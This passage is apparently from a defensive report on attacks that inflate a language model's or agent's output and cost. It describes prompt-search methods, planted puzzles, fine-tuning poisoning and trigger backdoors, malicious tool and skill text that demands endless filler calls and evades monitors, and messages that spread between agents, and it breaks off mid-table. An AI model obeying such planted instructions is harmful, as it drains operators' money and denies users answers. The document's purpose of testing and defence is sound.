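The format of the output also affects how often a model loops. Chen and Wang found that, at default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of replies to prompts for structured output, such as tables or the JSON data that programs exchange, and in none of its replies to prose prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 16% and 7%. An agent that passes structured data to tools may therefore be at more risk than a chatbot.

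### Sampling settings that lock a loop

Many services discard improbable tokens before picking one. A common method called top-p, with a threshold of 0.9, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang call this a lock. In the invented table, the lock would happen after three copies, and the chance of another copy would rise from 60% to 100%. The end token could no longer be picked, so only the length cap would stop the reply.

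In their tests, top-p at 0.9 left between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages locked, depending on the model, while sampling from the full vocabulary locked none. But turning top-p off prevented few loops, because a tiny chance of escape makes little difference within 3,000 tokens. With top-p off and a temperature of 0.6, 53 of 360 structured replies from Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit, compared with 59 at the default settings.

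### What repetition penalties cost

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already used in the reply. With a fixed penalty, the loop can still lock, but only at a higher probability. For example, subtracting one point from a token's score before applying top-p raises the locking threshold from 0.9 to about 0.96. A penalty that grows with each use eventually breaks the lock. Chen and Wang found that a frequency penalty counted over the whole context left no passages locked by the end of the test, but one counted over only the last 64 tokens left most of them locked in ten of the eleven models.

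Legitimate text also needs some repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong repetition penalty of 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B and asked it to write a Rust program. The penalty made the correct command "writeln!" less likely after its first use, and the model began writing "writable!", which doesn't exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code deteriorated and ran on to the maximum length, which the penalty was meant to prevent. A milder penalty of 1.15 did no harm in this test.

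DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is a more selective penalty, popular with people who run models on their own machines. The penalty on a token grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage it would extend. To protect formatting, DRY doesn't match text across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so the penalty stays small for short repeated lines. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY, and none had more than seven tokens between such marks.

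They then added a second penalty to DRY, which grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. This reduced the number of structured replies that looped to the limit from 150 out of 1,800 to none. But DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse expressions. Using the new penalty in place of DRY's restored the accuracy, and only one reply looped to the limit. The new penalty still interfered when users asked for exact copies of text, though less than DRY did.

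### Training a model not to loop

Changing the model itself can avoid some of these side effects. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repeated sentences so that each further copy would be half as likely as the one before. With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences in its output fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. An older training method reduced the share to 0.05%, but its output often had little to do with the prompt.

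In a recent method called final token preference optimization, developers collect a model's own looping replies, find the token that begins each loop, and train the model to favour other plausible tokens at that point. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a short training stage of this kind, added to the Arabic-centred Jais 3 models partly because one looping call can stall an agent's whole task.

Lazaridis and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 test prompts on which the original model looped 181 times. The best version had no detectable loops and kept its scores on other tests. A version trained for longer looped at least 23 times and scored sharply lower on six of seven tests. On Gemma 4 E4B, for which they had far less training data, the number of loops didn't change.

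Even with the best version, 113 of the 181 replies that had originally looped still ran to the token limit, though they no longer repeated themselves.

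## Testing a model for prompts that prolong its replies

The loops in the previous section began with ordinary requests. An attacker can search for prompts that prolong replies much more reliably, so a defender should run the same kind of search first. Depending on the method, the attacker may need a copy of the model, an ordinary account, control of a page the model reads, or a chance to alter its training data. A model that withstands one method may still be weak against another, so a tester has to test against all of them.

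### Strings that delay the end token

If the end token had the same probability q at every step, a reply would average 1/q tokens. Lowering q from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 would lengthen the average reply from 500 tokens to 10,000. In real text, q is close to zero in mid-sentence and rises sharply wherever a reply could reasonably stop, so an attacker mainly has to keep it low at those points.

Engorgio, a method from late 2024, searches for a string that prolongs a model's reply by making the end token improbable. The attacker needs the model's weights so that the search software can calculate how small changes to the string would alter that token's probability throughout the reply. The string it finds is usually gibberish. LoopLLM, a later method, searches for a string that makes the model repeat itself. Once the repetition is established, it keeps the end token improbable, so the string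 only has to start the loop.

Engorgio strings do badly at prolonging replies from models they weren't made for. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent three sets of these strings to ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The average reply length for each set ranged from 282 to 731 tokens, while the same models averaged 1,158 tokens on simple factual questions. One model, MiniMax-M2, accounted for most of the 731-token average.

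Having the model's weights helps less than one might expect. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chatter Attack* that Engorgio tries to control too much text. The software picks that text partly at random, so one unexpected token can send the reply somewhere the search did not cover. Their attack controls only the opening. It optimises a 20-token prefix to an ordinary question so that the model begins its reasoning with a short phrase of doubt. Two further terms in the objective keep the model attending to that phrase after words such as "wait", and keep its predictions uncertain.

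They compared the methods on three open reasoning models, using 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table gives average tokens per reply, with a cap of 16,384. (R1-7b is the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model from the previous section. The OverThink attack, which plants a distracting problem, comes up below.)

| Prompt | R1-7b | QwQ-32b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
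| Question alone | 424 | 991 | 253 |
| With an Engorgio string | 569 | 1,450 | 850 |
| With OverThink, best of four variants | 851 | 2,314 | 859 |
| With a plain instruction to be exhaustive | 884 | 2,634 | 1,055 |
| With the Chatter Attack, using the weights | 13,346 | 3,298 | 1,980 |
| With the Chatter Attack, without gradients | 7,847 | 3,150 | 1,183 |

The Chatter Attack lengthened replies most on R1-7b, by a factor of 31.5. Pipis and colleagues had found that this model looped in about half its replies to competition problems at temperature 0. QwQ rarely looped in those tests, and the attack lengthened its replies by a factor of only 3.3, compared with 2.7 for a simple instruction to be exhaustive. The attack may therefore depend partly on R1-7b's existing tendency to loop. It also worked better on R1-7b at low temperatures, where loops are more common, with replies averaging 14,984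 tokens at temperature 0.2 and 8,356 at 1.0.

The phrase of doubt seems to cause most of the added length, since replies from R1-7b still averaged 8,088 tokens without the two extra terms. The long replies were also often useless. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, R1-7b's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because replies reached the cap before giving an answer.

The version without gradients still uses the probabilities of particular tokens to score candidate prefixes, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ThinkTrap* that popular commercial services typically don't reveal these. Miao and colleagues also found the attack less effective on conversational models that don't reason explicitly. An operator that runs an open reasoning model should test for this attack, since an attacker can download the same weights and spend as long as they like searching for prefixes.

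### Searching with only the length of the reply

An attacker with an ordinary account can still measure the length of each reply, which is enough to guide a search. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoDoS, which uses a tree search to refine its prompts repeatedly based on the target's replies. The paper reports that AutoDoS increased response times by a factor of more than 250. When Liu and colleagues ran it, it drew an average of 32,285 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than any other method they tried, but only 4,199 from DeepSeek-R1. Its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens, so an attacker who pays by the token bears some of the cost.

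ThinkTrap uses prompts of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such prompts, far too many to try at random, so ThinkTrap searches over a vector z of 20 numbers instead. A fixed random matrix A turns z into E = Az, a list of 20 points in the space where a model represents tokens. ThinkTrap replaces each point with the nearest token in an open model's published token table and sends the resulting prompt to the target. After each batch, it moves the search towards the values of z that produced the longest replies.

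Li and colleagues tried this in June and July 2025 on eight models:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Magistral
- Lumimaid 70B
- DeepSeek-R1
- Microsoft's variant of DeepSeek-R1
- a small Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1
- Llama 3.2 3B
- a model they list as GPT-o4, which was probably o4-mini, judging by its price

ThinkTrap drew longer replies than four other approaches from seven of the eight models at every budget. The other approaches were hard open-ended questions, the same questions with a request for more detail, a method that swaps individual words, and the genetic search used to create sponge examples. On Llama 3.2, the genetic search did better than ThinkTrap when the budget was very small.

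A search succeeded if it found a prompt that produced a reply of 4,096 tokens, the maximum allowed. Searches on four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded with a budget of 10,000 output tokens, which cost about $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1 and $0.10 for Gemini. The other four models needed up to 100,000 tokens, which cost $0.44 for the OpenAI model.

These costs are low partly because the target was easy to reach. Reasoning models often write more than 4,096 tokens when nobody is attacking them. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, and 18,136 on AIME problems. A budget of 10,000 tokens also pays for only two replies at the cap, so the search can't have needed many attempts. The experiment shows that an attacker can cheaply find a short, meaningless prompt that costs as much as a real question of moderate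 difficulty. It can't show that thinking became "infinite", as the study's title has it, because every reply stopped at 4,096 tokens. (In separate tests on their own server, which come up later, Li and colleagues allowed 32,768.)

The prompts transferred poorly to unrelated models. Li and colleagues made a set for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then sent the same prompts to other models. Four other Llama-based models, with 70 to 405 billion parameters, consistently replied with fewer than 800 tokens. Four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Kimi K2, mostly stayed below 800 tokens too. Models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data often wrote more than 800 tokens, and frequently more than 4,096.

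They conclude that the weakness comes from the fine-tuning data. Another possible explanation is that the models trained on that data write more in response to any odd prompt, because they all reason at length before answering and most of the others don't. Engorgio's gibberish drew fewer than 450 tokens from DeepSeek-R1, which counts against this. Sending random 20-token strings to all the models would help show which explanation is right.

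In either case, a tester who only replays published strings will underestimate the risk, so the search has to be repeated on the model in use. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. The attack succeeded on Llama 3.2 but failed on the older Llama 2, apparently because Llama 2 couldn't write long replies at all.

### Plain requests for pointless work

An attacker may be able to ask for a very long reply instead of searching for a prompt that causes one, but this worked badly in 2024. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) sent seven models 125 requests to repeat, count, extend a pattern, or write very long articles and programs. The requests were for between 1,000 and 16,000 units of output, such as words or lines of code. Average replies stayed below 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early.

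Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NaturalSloth* that innocent-looking requests for impractical and meaningless tasks consistently caused excessive output across a wide range of commercial and open models. Anyone who can send a model a message can use this method. People wrote the first requests, and a group of cooperating models then expanded them into a larger, more varied dataset. Combining the requests with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals, made the replies even longer. Chen and colleagues also report significant limitations in existing defences.

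Gao and colleagues offer a possible reason for the change. They argue that a model's replies rarely grow much longer than the longest ones in its fine-tuning data, whatever the user asks for. If so, a developer who trains a model to write whole reports or programs also removes an accidental protection. The two studies used different requests, though, so comparing them doesn't show how much resistance has fallen.

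*BenchOverflow* is another set of plain-text tests. It tries nine ways of asking for too much output on nine models, with a limit of 5,000 new tokens. That limit is high enough to find requests that draw unusually long replies from a chatbot that normally answers in a paragraph, but testers can't tell a reply that would have ended at 6,000 tokens from one that would have run to 100,000.

### Puzzles that provoke long reasoning

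A reasoning model generates more reasoning for problems that appear harder, so a short puzzle can require a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write such puzzles. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many outputs and learns to favour those that score well.

Better puzzles make the target model reason for longer, so scoring them by sending them to the model becomes slower as they improve. In one study, the wait rose from 23 seconds for a weak puzzle to 191 for a strong one. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the target's internal state just after it has read the puzzle. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions were rough but good enough to rank puzzles. About 71% of the time, the network correctly identified which of two puzzles would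 make a model it hadn't seen in training reason for longer. An attacker needs an open model for this stage but can send the finished puzzles to a commercial model through an ordinary account.

The next table gives average tokens per reply, including reasoning, for five of the ten models. The ReasoningBomb column is for puzzles of up to 256 tokens. The column before it is for puzzles that Qwen3-8B wrote from the same instructions without special training.

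| Model | Simple facts | AIME 2024 | Untrained puzzles | ReasoningBomb | OverThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 195 | 3,738 | 2,958 | 4,148 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 15,721 | 21,538 | 1,067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 20,465 | 24,701 | 10,754 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,400 | 6,783 | 11,301 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 15,949 | 21,646 | 5,415 |
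| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 13,904 | 18,759 | 7,928 |

Training the puzzle writer lengthened replies by 35% on average, but by only 6% for GPT-5. A tester can therefore get most of the effect by asking an ordinary model to write difficult puzzles, without building a reinforcement-learning system.

How much longer the replies are than normal depends on which prompts are used for comparison. Replies to ReasoningBomb's prompts were 16 times as long as those to simple factual questions, but only 1.6 times as long as those to AIME problems. Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 287 for their shortest puzzles. Unlike the amplification factor used earlier, this ratio is the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt, so a short honest question can also score highly. AIME problems, for example, had a ratio of 97.

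GPT-5 ran at a medium reasoning setting, while Claude and Gemini each had a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens, which may explain why GPT-5 appears the most resistant of the three commercial models. All three models date from 2025, so these results provide little evidence about their successors, which may reason more efficiently or have larger budgets that an attack could waste.

### Problems planted in documents and questions

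OverThink, from early 2025, describes an attack in which the attacker plants a demanding but irrelevant problem in a document that the model may retrieve while answering someone else's question. The attacker must control the document but doesn't need an account.

The effect varies so much between models, and sometimes between replies to the same prompt, that a tester who tries one model once could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested the version of OverThink that doesn't depend on the user's question. MiniMax-M2 averaged 31,498 tokens, compared with 947 on simple factual questions. Under the same attack, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,067 tokens and Qwen3-32B averaged 2,555, though Qwen3-32B's replies to the same prompt often differed by thousands of tokens.

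The victim may not notice anything wrong, because the longer replies can still be correct. When Miao and colleagues used OverThink on QwQ, the most effective variant made replies to arithmetic questions 2.3 times as long, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

An attacker can also hide extra work in the wording of a question. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) encoded parts of questions so that the model had to decode them before it could answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, this made the replies of OpenAI's o3 model more than 2.7 times as long. Accuracy remained comparable, so checking whether answers are correct won't reveal this kind of attack.

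### Fine-tuning data that removes the limit

If the longest training example limits the length of a model's replies, as Gao and colleagues propose, an attacker can also raise that limit by adding a longer example to the training data. They call this attack P-DoS, for poisoning-based denial of service.

Researchers tested a poisoning attack in 2024 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model with their own examples. Each training set had nine normal examples and one very long, repetitive one. Before poisoning, GPT-4o averaged 489 tokens when asked to repeat something many times. After training that cost less than $1, it wrote 16,384, the most it could produce. The smaller GPT-4o mini went from 584 tokens to the same maximum. On ordinary requests, the length and quality of replies barely changed.

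In the main experiment, the poisoned model gave longer replies only when asked for repetition, and its replies to requests for articles or code stayed the same length. Poisoning a model with a long article or program instead of the repetitive example didn't produce runaway replies. The attack also requires a victim to run the altered model. The experiment used versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning services still accept such data.

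Gao and colleagues also describe backdoors that a publisher of open models can create by removing the end token from training examples that contain a chosen trigger. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then writes without stopping. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by sending prompts, so it is more practical to check where a model came from and to inspect the training data for replies that are extremely long, highly repetitive or missing an end token. An operator that fine-tunes its own model can also run the same long-output requests before and after training.

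### A test procedure

The tester should use the finished product, with its real system prompt, tools, temperature and reasoning setting, because all of these affect length. A higher temperature, for example, shortened replies to the Chatter Attack but lengthened those to ThinkTrap. Li and colleagues confined their stress tests to servers they had permission to use and sent commercial services only a limited number of queries. An operator that rents a model should get the provider's agreement before doing more than that.

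The tester first measures normal use, recording separately how many tokens the product uses on easy questions, typical ones and the hardest legitimate ones. The median, 95th percentile and maximum for each group give a more useful baseline than the average alone, because some models' reply lengths vary widely even without an attack. Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, averaged 4,464 tokens on simple factual questions, and three replies to the same question typically varied by nearly that much in either direction.

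The attack tests should then include plain requests for pointless work, newly generated puzzles, and ordinary questions with documents that contain irrelevant problems. If the model's weights are public, the tester should also run an optimised search on that exact model. A length-guided search works for any model, and it should have a fixed token budget so that the tester knows the cost in advance. The tester should repeat the whole set when the model, its fine-tuning or its reasoning setting changes.

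Each prompt needs several samples. Liu and colleagues used three, which is reasonable for comparing averages over many prompts but too few to find rare runaways reliably. If a prompt causes a runaway with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, that chance is 27% with three samples, and reaching 95% takes 29. A tester can save money by sampling every prompt three times, then sampling the worst ones another 30 times.

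The cap on reply length has to be well above the longest normal reply, or the test will only measure the cap. Even a cap of 32,768 tokens was too low for Nemotron on the shortest ReasoningBomb puzzles, where its replies averaged 32,530 tokens, so their full length is unknown. To limit the cost, the tester can cap a first pass at 32,000 tokens and then rerun only the prompts that hit that cap. At Opus 5.5's price, a first pass of 1,000 replies would cost at most $640, compared with $2,560 for 1,000 replies of 128,000 tokens. The results should include the stall rate, because an average that treats capped replies as finished is too low. A further run at the product's normal cap shows whether users would still get an answer.

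A tester can't tell waste from legitimate work by length alone. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on competition mathematics and 21,538 on ReasoningBomb puzzles, so any limit that reliably blocked the puzzles would also cut off many of the mathematics solutions. When an attack adds something to an ordinary question, the tester can send the question with and without the addition. If the two answers are equally good, the extra tokens in the longer reply are waste.

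A puzzle or a pointless request has no clean version to compare with. For a puzzle, the tester can lower the reasoning setting and see whether the answer gets worse. For a pointless request, the tester has to judge whether any real user of the product would want the output. Customers have no reason to make a customer-service bot count to 100,000, but someone using a writing tool may have good reason to ask for a 20,000-word draft. The test set should also include legitimate long tasks like this draft, so that the operator can later check what a proposed limit would break.

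## Finding loops through tools, retries and other agents

Testing prompts one at a time measures the length of single replies, so it misses faults in which every reply is short but something outside the model keeps triggering another. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes such a case. Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive a project. The agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer he accessed remotely, while he was travelling in Europe and not checking it. OpenAI kept charging him $5 for more credit, on some days more than 20 times, and he paid just under $500 in total.

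Nobody was attacking him. The agent would have stopped when its credit ran out, but he had set no limit on automatic top-ups, so the account kept refilling.

Most agents contain several feedback paths, routes by which a model's output or its consequences return to a model as input. A defender has to find each path and check that it has an effective bound, a limit that always stops the loop, whatever the model or its tools return.

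### Loops that nothing is certain to stop

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop, which it defines as a feedback path with no effective bound that repeatedly triggers costly steps or steps that enlarge the stored history. Agents normally work by repeating steps, so repetition alone isn't a fault. Despite the name, the loop may end after a round or two nearly every time, but it still counts as a failure because nothing forces it to end.

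Frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, already offer limits. LangChain and CrewAI can cap the number of iterations, LangGraph the number of steps, and OpenAI's Agents SDK the number of turns. But a developer may leave the limit out, turn it off or attach it to the wrong part of the program. Suppose one model writes a draft in at most ten turns, and another judges the draft and sends it back until it is good enough. Each new draft gets another ten turns, and nothing limits the number of drafts, so the program can run forever.

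A loop can also have an exit condition but no limit on how many times it runs. The open-source project Bisheng has a function that keeps calling a model as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. Each time the model calls web search, the function adds the exchange to the history and sends the longer history back. The loop ends if a reply contains no tool call, but nothing guarantees that this will happen. The function also contains a "break" statement that a quick reader might mistake for a safeguard, but it only exits a smaller loop inside the main one.

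Hou and colleagues classify feedback paths by what decides whether the loop repeats: a fixed rule in the code, the model's output, a tool's result, outside state, an error, or a mixture of these. They assume attackers who can't change the code but can send prompts, documents, web addresses and support tickets. These inputs can influence everything on that list except the fixed rule, so an effective bound has to be a count, a time limit or a budget that ordinary code enforces.

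### How a scanner looks for them

Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, that reads an agent's Python source code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. It translates the project into a common description that records the loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits. This is necessary because frameworks express the same behaviour differently. In LangGraph, for example, a developer connects steps into a chart, and a loop may exist only as two connections that lead back to each other.
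2. It joins these records into a graph whose arrows show what can run after what, including calls that the framework makes by itself.
3. It looks for groups of steps in which every step can eventually lead to every other, since any such group could repeat. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and if it contains something costly or a history that grows. It drops ordinary repetition, such as reading a list of results page by page.
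4. For each remaining group, it works out what decides whether to continue and whether any limit applies to that particular repetition. A limit elsewhere in the program doesn't count.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews what is left. It can only remove candidates, for example by pointing to a limit that the earlier steps misread.

The researchers ran the scanner on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, containing 33 million lines of code. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74. Two researchers read all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the path had a bound that the scanner did not recognise, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations.

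| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 25.0% |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversation between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 20.6% |
| Workflow whose steps lead back to each other | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 10.3% |
| Delegation to, or evaluation by, another agent | 5 | 7.4% |

"Confirmed" here means that people read the code and agreed that no strong bound covered the path. They didn't run the programs to trigger a runaway, so the 68 are places where one could happen. LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of them, but we can't tell whether those two are riskier than the other frameworks without knowing how many of the projects used each one.

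The number of failures the scanner missed is harder to establish. Hou and colleagues compared it with two other methods: a coding agent that examined whole projects and a language model that read files one by one. These methods' extra alerts included seven real failures that the scanner hadn't reported. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate, with three minutes per project. Seven is therefore a minimum, and the comparison gives no information about the other 6,285 projects.

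An operator checking one product can skip the last step. Its results varied, with three identical runs keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and a smaller model kept 136 candidates but only 41 of the failures. Without that step, the scan took under four seconds per project and left an average of 1.3 candidates per project across the 264 projects, few enough for a developer to read easily.

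### A planner that retries until its output parses

One of the confirmed failures is in LiteRAG, a small open-source project. The program asks a model for a plan, and a parser tries to turn the text into data the rest of the program can use. A flag called "success" starts as false, and the code repeats the request until the flag becomes true.

If the parser can't read the plan, it raises an error, which the code catches and ignores. The marker stays false, so the program calls the model again. If the parser can read the plan but a later check rejects it, the code sets the marker back to false and the program calls the model again. The loop has no retry limit, time limit or token budget.

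Ordinary testing would rarely reveal the problem. If each attempt fails with probability f, independently of the others, the program makes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. That is about 1.05 attempts at a 5% failure rate, where a developer might never see a third attempt, and ten at a 90% failure rate. If an attacker finds a single request that makes every plan fail, the program never stops.

Failures also tend to be correlated. If the program sends the same prompt each time at temperature 0, a reply that failed once will probably fail again. Loops inside the model can also cause failures, because a reply that repeats itself until it reaches the length cap usually ends partway through its data, and the parser can't read the incomplete result. A program like this one would then send the prompt again after each runaway reply. Chen and Wang found that structured output was more prone to such loops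 than prose.

NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant, an example application published for other developers to build on, has a similar fault. If the model's reply contains neither text nor a tool call, the code adds a message asking for real output and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt makes the history longer, so each one costs more than the last. NIST's taxonomy includes an attack that makes a model end its reply before it has written anything. In most products this produces a blank answer, but if it worked against this assistant, it could cause an endless series of paid requests.

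### Tracing the paths in one product

A scanner that covers Python and eight frameworks will miss paths in other languages, in custom schedulers and in services run by other companies. A developer can trace these paths by following the output of each model call everywhere it goes. Wherever that output leads back to a model call, the developer should record what decides whether the loop continues, which counter or timer stops it, and what resets the counter, since many limits fail when the counter is reset.

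| Route back to a model | What decides whether to continue | How a limit can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The model's next request | The limit applies to each reply, not to the whole task |
| Retry | A parser or a remote service | Several layers each retry, and their limits multiply |
| Review of a draft | Another model's judgement | Each new draft starts a new count |
| Message to another agent | Whatever the recipient writes | Each message starts a new run with its own count |
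| Shared file or memory | Whoever reads it next | No single program handles the whole path |
| Scheduled job | The clock | The job continues after the task is over |

Nested retry limits still cap the number of calls, but they multiply, so the cap may be higher than the developer expects. If a tool, the agent that calls it and the workflow around them each make up to three attempts, one request can cause 27 calls.

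After reading the code to find where a bound should be, a developer can test whether it works. The developer replaces the model with a few lines of code that always request another tool call, and the tools with code that always returns an error. If the run doesn't end, the path has no effective bound. The test uses no tokens and doesn't require a prompt that triggers the loop. In another version, the tools always succeed, but each result includes a request for one more step. This imitates an attack that researchers have tried in several forms.

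### Tools that ask for one more call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any compatible program offer functions to any compatible agent. An operator may use an MCP server that a stranger wrote. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues took harmless MCP servers and changed only the text the model receives, namely the tool descriptions and the messages the tools return.

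The altered tool returns its real result only after the agent has made a series of calls, each of which must include a long stretch of filler text. After an acceptable call, the tool returns a progress message and a prompt for the next call. If the agent abbreviates the filler, the tool returns an instruction to repeat the step. After the last call, it returns the correct result, and the user receives a normal answer.

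The amplification factors of up to 658 mentioned earlier come from this experiment, where the lowest factor for any combination of model and benchmark was 65. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3's energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. A harmless workload on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed. Llama still completed the task under attack 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.1% normally. Completion rates fell further for other models. Qwen3-32B's dropped from 94.6% to 80.5%, so some users would have noticed that something was wrong.

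Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to refine the wording, but an attacker could do a lot of damage without one. A handwritten version made the models write an average of about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per task, compared with 57,000 to 90,000 for the refined version.

The attack needed only six tool calls, the same budget the researchers gave another method for a fair comparison. At that rate, Llama's average of 81,830 tokens is about 13,600 per call, below the cap of 16,384 per reply. The attack would therefore not have triggered that cap or a limit of ten calls per task. When Zhou and colleagues imposed tighter limits on whole sessions, the attack used fewer tokens, but it tended to use up whatever allowance remained and often still completed the task.

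Monitoring didn't help much either. A filter for improbable text found nothing unusual in the tool's messages. The researchers also asked the model whether its own behaviour looked suspicious, and gave two safety classifiers the full record of each run. None of these checks flagged more than 3% of the attacked runs. The classifiers look for harmful content, and a tool's request for a long form contains none.

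These tests ran in a simulator, where each task needed only one tool and the tools returned prepared results. An agent in everyday use starts with a larger context and has other tools available, and both differences matter.

### The same attack on a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the attack to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Users can install OpenClaw skills from a public registry with one command. The researchers wrote a skill that disguised the filler as a verification procedure and installed it on their own systems. They tested three strengths of the attack on three commercial models. The table compares normal requests with the strongest version, using medians and list prices.

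| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Factor | Cost, normal | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

These factors are far below those from the simulator, partly because OpenClaw agents can run code. Instead of writing out the filler token by token, the models wrote short scripts to produce it. Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens of output in the strongest attack, although it had begun by writing some of the filler itself. DeepSeek turned to scripts early, so its input stayed between 148,000 and 155,000 tokens at all three attack strengths. Dong and colleagues tried changing the required text at every step so that the agent couldn't reuse an old script, but DeepSeek read the new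 value and updated the script.

Even with the scripts, the model had to reread the context at each extra call. In OpenClaw, the context includes the instructions for every skill the user has enabled. Normal requests therefore use many tokens too, which raises the denominator of the amplification factor. Gemini has the highest factor in the table mainly because its normal requests were so small. Sonnet read more additional tokens, about 250,000 compared with Gemini's 205,000.

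The dollar amounts are upper limits, because Dong and colleagues charged every input token at the full price. For Sonnet, about 295,000 of the 310,000 tokens came from the cache. At Sonnet 5.5's current prices, the same run would cost about 67 cents without a discount and 11 cents if all those tokens counted as cache reads.

In the strongest attack, Sonnet's context filled up, the software compressed it, and the agent never completed the task or returned the result. The user would still have paid for the run, which was the most expensive in the study.

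How much users would notice depends on the interface. A chat window may list every tool call, while a terminal may show only a short progress message, and a scheduled job shows nothing while it runs. In one Gemini run that Dong and colleagues examined closely, the attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds. Someone waiting for a headline would probably notice that delay, but nobody would be watching if the job ran overnight.

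For an agent that can run code, the Clawdrain figures are a better guide than the simulator's. An agent that can only call a fixed set of tools has to write the filler itself, so the simulator may be closer to its worst case. (Giving an agent a shell just to make this attack cheaper would be a poor trade.)

### Instructions to repeat an action

Earlier attacks simply told the agent to repeat itself. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added such an instruction to the user's request in 144 test cases, using a language model to simulate the tools. Agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 59.4% of the tasks, up from 15.3% without the attack. The failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2.

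These models are now several generations old, but the study's comparison of entry points is still useful. The researchers built two working agents, one that handled Gmail and one that analysed spreadsheet files. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on the Gmail agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent when the instruction was in the user's request. The rate fell to 20% when the instruction was planted in an incoming email. The attack never worked from a spreadsheet file or from the agents' stored memory.

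An outsider usually has to plant the instruction in an email or a file, because normally only the user can type the request. The high success rates for typed attacks therefore apply mostly to public-facing agents whose operator pays for every request. The planted instruction succeeded in 60% of the Gmail tests when it asked for one specific wrong action, which was more often than when it asked for endless repetition.

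Zhang, Tan and colleagues measured failed tasks, not cost. Their agents stopped when they reached the maximum number of iterations, but the attack still denied the user an answer. An effective iteration limit restricts the damage to the length of one run, but the user may have to start again.

### Messages that spread between agents

When agents can write to each other, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an instruction can spread. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a message that leads an agent to keep repeating it to itself and to pass it on to its neighbours. They count an agent as blocked if it gives the same useless response from some point onward.

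They tested groups of agents that could talk freely, built with the frameworks AutoGen and Camel, and gave the message to a randomly chosen agent. For comparison, they also tested a simpler instruction adapted from *Breaking Agents*, which told an agent to repeat its last action and ask the others to do so. This table shows the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten, over ten trials.

| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler instruction | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler instruction |
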